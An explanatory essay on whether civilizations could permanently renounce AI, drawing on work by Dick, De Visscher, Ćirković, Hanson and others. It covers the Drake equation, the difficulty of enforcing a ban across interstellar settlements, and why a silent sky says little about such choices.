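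People have given up some things for more than a thousand years, though not technologies. Jews have avoided pork for more than 2,000 years and Muslims for about 1,400, far longer than any state has enforced the rule. AI Impacts lists dietary restrictions among the cases it has yet to investigate. These restrictions suggest that people can turn down something useful for a very long time without a police state. But other food is available, one person's lapse doesn't undermine anyone else's observance, and eating pork gives a country no military advantage.

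## What renunciation would imply about intelligence elsewhere

If one civilization can give up AI for good, others may have done so, and some of the oldest civilizations could be living without it. If every ban eventually fails, nearly all of the oldest civilizations should have built AI. Nobody has found another civilization, so both sides base their arguments on the ages of stars and Earth's history.

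### Dick's postbiological universe

Steven Dick calls a universe in which most intelligence is artificial "postbiological". His case for it begins with how old civilizations could be. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took roughly as long to appear around them as it did on Earth, the first civilizations could be 7.5 billion years old, and the oldest in our galaxy 4 to 5 billion.

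How long civilizations survive is much less certain, since the only known example has had radio for about a century. Dick cites estimates that a comet or asteroid large enough to bring down a civilization strikes about every 300,000 years, and that mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen tens of millions of years apart. A civilization that learned to prevent such disasters, or to live away from its planet, could last for billions of years.

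Over such spans culture matters more than biology because it changes far faster. Dick admits that nobody has a good theory of how cultures evolve, so he relies on his Intelligence Principle, according to which the main force in cultural evolution is the effort to keep and improve knowledge and intelligence, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick expects AI to be the main way of doing this, so he thinks a civilization will probably become a mixture of people and machines within a few centuries of inventing computers, and will almost certainly be artificial after 1,000 years. If civilizations last a billion years and are biological only for the first thousand, one in a million is biological at any given time.

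A lasting renunciation would contradict the Intelligence Principle but not the rest of Dick's argument. He allows for exceptions, writing that any society able to increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". He also accepts that forecasters such as Kurzweil may have underestimated the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology, and he mentions Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. But he expects the Intelligence Principle to prevail over such objections in the long run. That reply is circular because it assumes the principle holds, and a civilization that permanently restrained its technology would be a counterexample.

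Dick's remark about peril is a better argument, but it depends on a civilization having rivals. His example is *Homo sapiens*, which outcompeted other human species. A civilization with one government and no neighbours within many light-years would be in much less danger until another civilization reached it.

Temporary bans would barely change Dick's figure. If every civilization stayed biological for 10,000 years instead of 1,000, only one in 100,000 would be biological at any time. But if 1% of civilizations gave up AI permanently and lasted as long as the others, about 1% would be biological, 10,000 times Dick's figure.

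If only some civilizations gave up AI, most intelligence would still be artificial, and the renouncers might not last as long. Suppose half of all civilizations give up AI and survive for 10 million years before a natural disaster ends them, while the other half build it and survive for a billion years. Only about 1% of the civilizations existing at any time would then lack AI. With those lifespans, renouncers would outnumber the rest only if more than 99% of civilizations gave up AI.

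### Abstention in the Drake equation

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, put numbers on the question with the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many detectable civilizations the galaxy contains:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the product of the rate at which stars form (R\*), the share of stars with planets (fp), the number of potentially habitable planets per star (ne), the shares of those planets that develop life (fl), intelligence (fi) and detectable technology (fc), and the number of years the technology lasts (L). Most of these values are unknown, so De Visscher had a computer draw each one at random from a wide range, at least 100,000 times, and count how often each kind of intelligence appeared.

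| Input | Range in the main scenario |
|---|---|
| New stars in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 10% to 100% |
| Potentially habitable planets per star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those planets that develop life | Median 13%, but under 1 in 100,000 in a tenth of the draws |
| Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.1% to 100% |
| Share of intelligent species able to communicate between stars | 1% to 100% |
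| Share of intelligent species that make an AI able to do so | 0.01% to 100% |
| Lifetime of a biological civilization | 100 to 10 billion years, median 1,000 |
| Lifetime of an AI | 100 to 10 billion years, median 1 million |

Making AI is one extra hurdle in this model. De Visscher assumed that it stops as many species as learning to communicate between stars does, so the lowest possible share is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The next table gives the share of draws in which each kind of intelligence dominated.

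| Scenario | AI in the Milky Way | Biological in the Milky Way | Neither in the Milky Way | AI in the universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 48% | 16% | 36% | 99.5% |
| Biological civilizations last as long as AI | 48% | 29% | 23% | 99.5% |
| AI lasts much longer (median 100 million years) | 75% | 3% | 22% | 99.97% |
| Life is extremely rare | 3.5% | 1.5% | 95% | 25% |

De Visscher's model has no separate term for abstention, so a species that refuses to build AI counts the same as one that can't or that dies out first. The model does allow for widespread refusal, because in some draws only about one communicating species in 100 goes on to make AI. But De Visscher chose the range for this share by analogy with a different hurdle, without evidence about what civilizations decide. The range also excludes the case that matters most here, a share at or very near zero.

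De Visscher counts a region as dominated by AI if it contains at least one AI, reasoning that machines would spread much faster than their makers. When biological civilizations last as long as AI does, the median result for the Milky Way is about 68 biological civilizations and less than one AI. AI still counts as dominant more often because of this rule. The near-certainty of AI dominance across the whole universe comes mostly from the universe's size, since De Visscher counts AI as present if there is more than one for every ten billion galaxies.

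### A hundred civilizations

Far fewer civilizations are enough to make some AI likely. Suppose there are 100, and each independently has a 90% chance of giving up AI for good. The chance that all of them do so is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000, so at least one almost certainly builds AI.

On average, though, only ten of the hundred build it. The calculation is a good argument against a universe without AI, but it does not support Dick's claim that most civilizations become artificial. For an even chance that none of the hundred builds AI, each would need a 99.3% chance of renouncing it. For the same even chance with a million civilizations, each could have at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of building it.

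Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, applies the same kind of reasoning to why we see no other civilizations. A civilization could cross the galaxy in between 1 million and 100 million years, and the typical Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than ours, so others have had plenty of time to get here. Like Hart, Ćirković distrusts any explanation that requires many civilizations to independently act the same way. He prefers a cause that affects many at once, such as a gamma-ray burst, an explosion that might cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy.

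Renunciation is a weak explanation by this standard, unless something leads every civilization to it. The most likely candidate is a fact about AI itself. If early attempts to build AI always went wrong in an obvious but survivable way, civilizations that had never met might all decide to give it up. Even a 5% chance that such a fact exists and leads every civilization to renounce AI permanently would raise the chance of 100 renunciations from 0.003% to about 5%.

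The effect of one exception depends on whether it spreads. An AI that stayed near its own star would not affect the other 99 civilizations. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that spreading would take few resources for a civilization with self-sustaining automated industry in space. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large power station produces in half a day, and could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

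Sergey Popov argues that rational AI might see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev replies that it could still want backups of its knowledge in other star systems, and that if even one old civilization did, its probes could seed a large region. He concludes that probably no such civilization ever arose close enough to reach us.

### Why settlements strain a ban

Expansion also makes a ban harder for a civilization to keep. Every self-sufficient settlement is another faction that could build AI, and in the earlier hazard model the risks from separate factions add up. If each inhabited system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the ban each year, and nobody reversed any breaches, a ban in a single system would have a half-life of about 69,000 years. Settling the 100 nearest stars would cut that to about 690 years, and settling the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years would cut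 it to about seven years.

Distance also makes breaches harder to reverse. If a settlement 10 light-years away starts a forbidden project, the news takes at least 10 years to reach home, and a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 100 to get there. At 100 light-years, the news and the ship together take 1,100 years, whereas people on Earth went from the first electronic computers to today's AI in about 80.

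The settlers would also grow apart from the people who sent them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of treating a whole species as one culture. Once messages take a large part of a lifetime to arrive, separate colonies can no longer act together, and no ruler could govern beyond the distance that light travels in a lifetime. Each settlement would therefore decide for itself whether the founders had been right to ban AI.

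Past empires suggest a much tighter limit. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months, and the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away. A civilization could therefore stay within this limit while spreading to all the planets of its own star, though its inspectors would travel much more slowly than its messages.

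A central authority might be unable to check whether colonies in other galaxies had kept to a renunciation of AI. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) describes a civilization that spreads from galaxy to galaxy at high speed. Some of its colonies would be so far away that the home galaxy could never observe them.

Forethought considers it a "statistical inevitability" that some settlement among billions of galaxies will go badly wrong. Its concern is that settlers could waste resources, cause vast suffering or perhaps destroy the universe, not that they could break an AI ban. The proposed remedy is to put a superintelligent AI on every probe. The AI would be powerful enough to control the new settlement and would stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board. A civilization that had renounced AI could not use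 this remedy.

Human governors and garrisons would be a poor substitute for AI. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) proposes judging any plan for governing other star systems by whether it is technically possible, politically feasible and sustainable in the long term. Stationing soldiers light-years from home might one day be technically possible, but their replacements would take generations to arrive, and by then the garrison would consist of people born in the settlement.

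### Staying small

A civilization that wanted its ban to last for millions of years might therefore have to avoid colonizing space. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that a central government could insist on this for more general reasons. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias, imagines a world government that has brought population growth, economic competition and value drift under control. Independent colonies could undo this by changing the rules and competing with the home world. A lasting failure to control even one colony could cancel the government's earlier successes, and the problem would get worse as colonies became more numerous and more distant. Such a government might well ban colonization "beyond some manageable limits".

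In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson names a stable, restrictive world government as the biggest long-run obstacle to humanity's spread through the galaxy. He also considers a middle course, in which settlers leave under permanent control from Earth, but thinks it unlikely because it would be extremely hard to do. One reader doubted that any of these arrangements could last half a billion years, about how long Hanson thinks Earth will remain fit for advanced life.

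AI could run the government Hanson has in mind. But a government that had banned AI would have another reason to keep people at home, and the ban would make that easier. Ivliev's cheap probes need machines that can repair themselves and make spare parts without human help. Without such machines, settlers would need ships that could keep people alive for centuries, which would be at least as hard to prepare in secret as a Ming treasure fleet.

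People might also prefer to stay at home. Carl Sagan and William Newman, quoted in Centauri Dreams (2017), imagined a society whose members live for an extremely long time. Because travel between stars is more dangerous than staying put, natural selection would gradually remove anyone without a deep desire for a long life, leaving a civilization committed to stasis and averse to colonization. Such people might be good at keeping a ban on AI, although a treatment that promised still longer life would strongly tempt them to break it.

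Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, think that limited resources could keep civilizations small even if nobody forbade expansion. They question the assumption that intelligent beings expand exponentially. Human populations that grew this way have often exhausted their resources and collapsed, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have grown slowly. If exponential growth is unsustainable everywhere, civilizations either slow down or collapse, so we would expect to see no galactic empires even if intelligence were common.

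Slow growth would help a renunciation last because it creates few new factions. But it isn't evidence of renunciation, since a slow-growing civilization could still use AI widely. Growth would also have to be very slow to explain why no civilization has reached Earth. The galaxy's disk is about 100,000 light-years across. A civilization that set out five billion years ago and still had not crossed it would have averaged less than 6 kilometres a second, about a third of the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. In practice, it would have had to stop expanding for good.

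A civilization that stays in one star system is exposed to natural disasters and, eventually, to the death of its star. It is also vulnerable to any civilization that did expand. Hanson accepts that this would be a great disadvantage, but thinks a government might ignore an encounter that could be a billion years away. Tokugawa Japan was in much the same position, because it was safe from foreign guns only until foreign ships arrived.

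### What a silent sky can tell us

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists signs that a galaxy-spanning civilization might leave, including artificial radio beacons, waste heat from structures built around stars to collect their energy, and alien objects in the solar system. Astronomers have found none of them. Ivliev reports that one survey looked for galaxies in which a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case.

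These results are evidence against civilizations that fill whole galaxies and use enormous amounts of energy. They are weak evidence about smaller civilizations, and they could also miss large ones that expand fast. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call civilizations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they don't. In their model, loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. We see none because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they arrive soon after they become visible, and we could not have evolved in a region they had already taken. Our failure to see any is therefore compatible with AI having already filled about half the universe.

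Under the model, quiet neighbours are probably scarce too. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, and the quiet stage lasts a million years on average, we should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 ever become loud. We should expect one to be active there now only if fewer than about 1 in 10 million do. Renouncing AI and banning expansion might keep nearly all civilizations quiet, but so would early extinction.

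AI civilizations could be quiet too. De Visscher suggests that AI would have no interest in us and would regard any signal we could detect as wasted energy. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from Dick's Intelligence Principle and conclude that AI civilizations would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where searches of nearby Sun-like stars would not find them. The minimum energy needed to process a piece of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could in principle process about 100 times as much information as one at room temperature with the same energy.

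From a distance, then, very different histories could look the same.

| What happened | Sign across the galaxy | What a closer search might find |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization gave up AI and stayed at home | None | Radio signals, a planet with life, perhaps small probes |
| A civilization died out | None | A planet with life, an automatic beacon still running, old probes |
| AI took over but stayed quiet | None | Small probes, faint heat, machines in cold regions |
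| No civilization ever arose | None | Nothing artificial |

The sky would be silent in all four histories, so the silence does little to change their relative odds. Someone who already thought lasting renunciation unlikely has no reason to think it more likely because of the silence.

Closer searches could rule out some possibilities. Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend looking in the solar system for alien probes, which could be only 1 to 10 metres across and might have escaped notice. Finding a probe would prove that somebody had built it, but its makers might be alive, extinct or artificial. Oxygen and methane in a distant planet's atmosphere would be a sign of life, though not necessarily of intelligence.

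A radio message from a biological civilization would be more informative. Dick estimates that only one civilization in a million is biological at any time, so finding one early in the search would suggest that many stay biological for much longer than 1,000 years. But he also expects AI to be less inclined to send messages, so a radio search would tend to find biological civilizations first even if they were rare. Astronomers would also have to find out whether the senders had decided against AI or had not built it yet.
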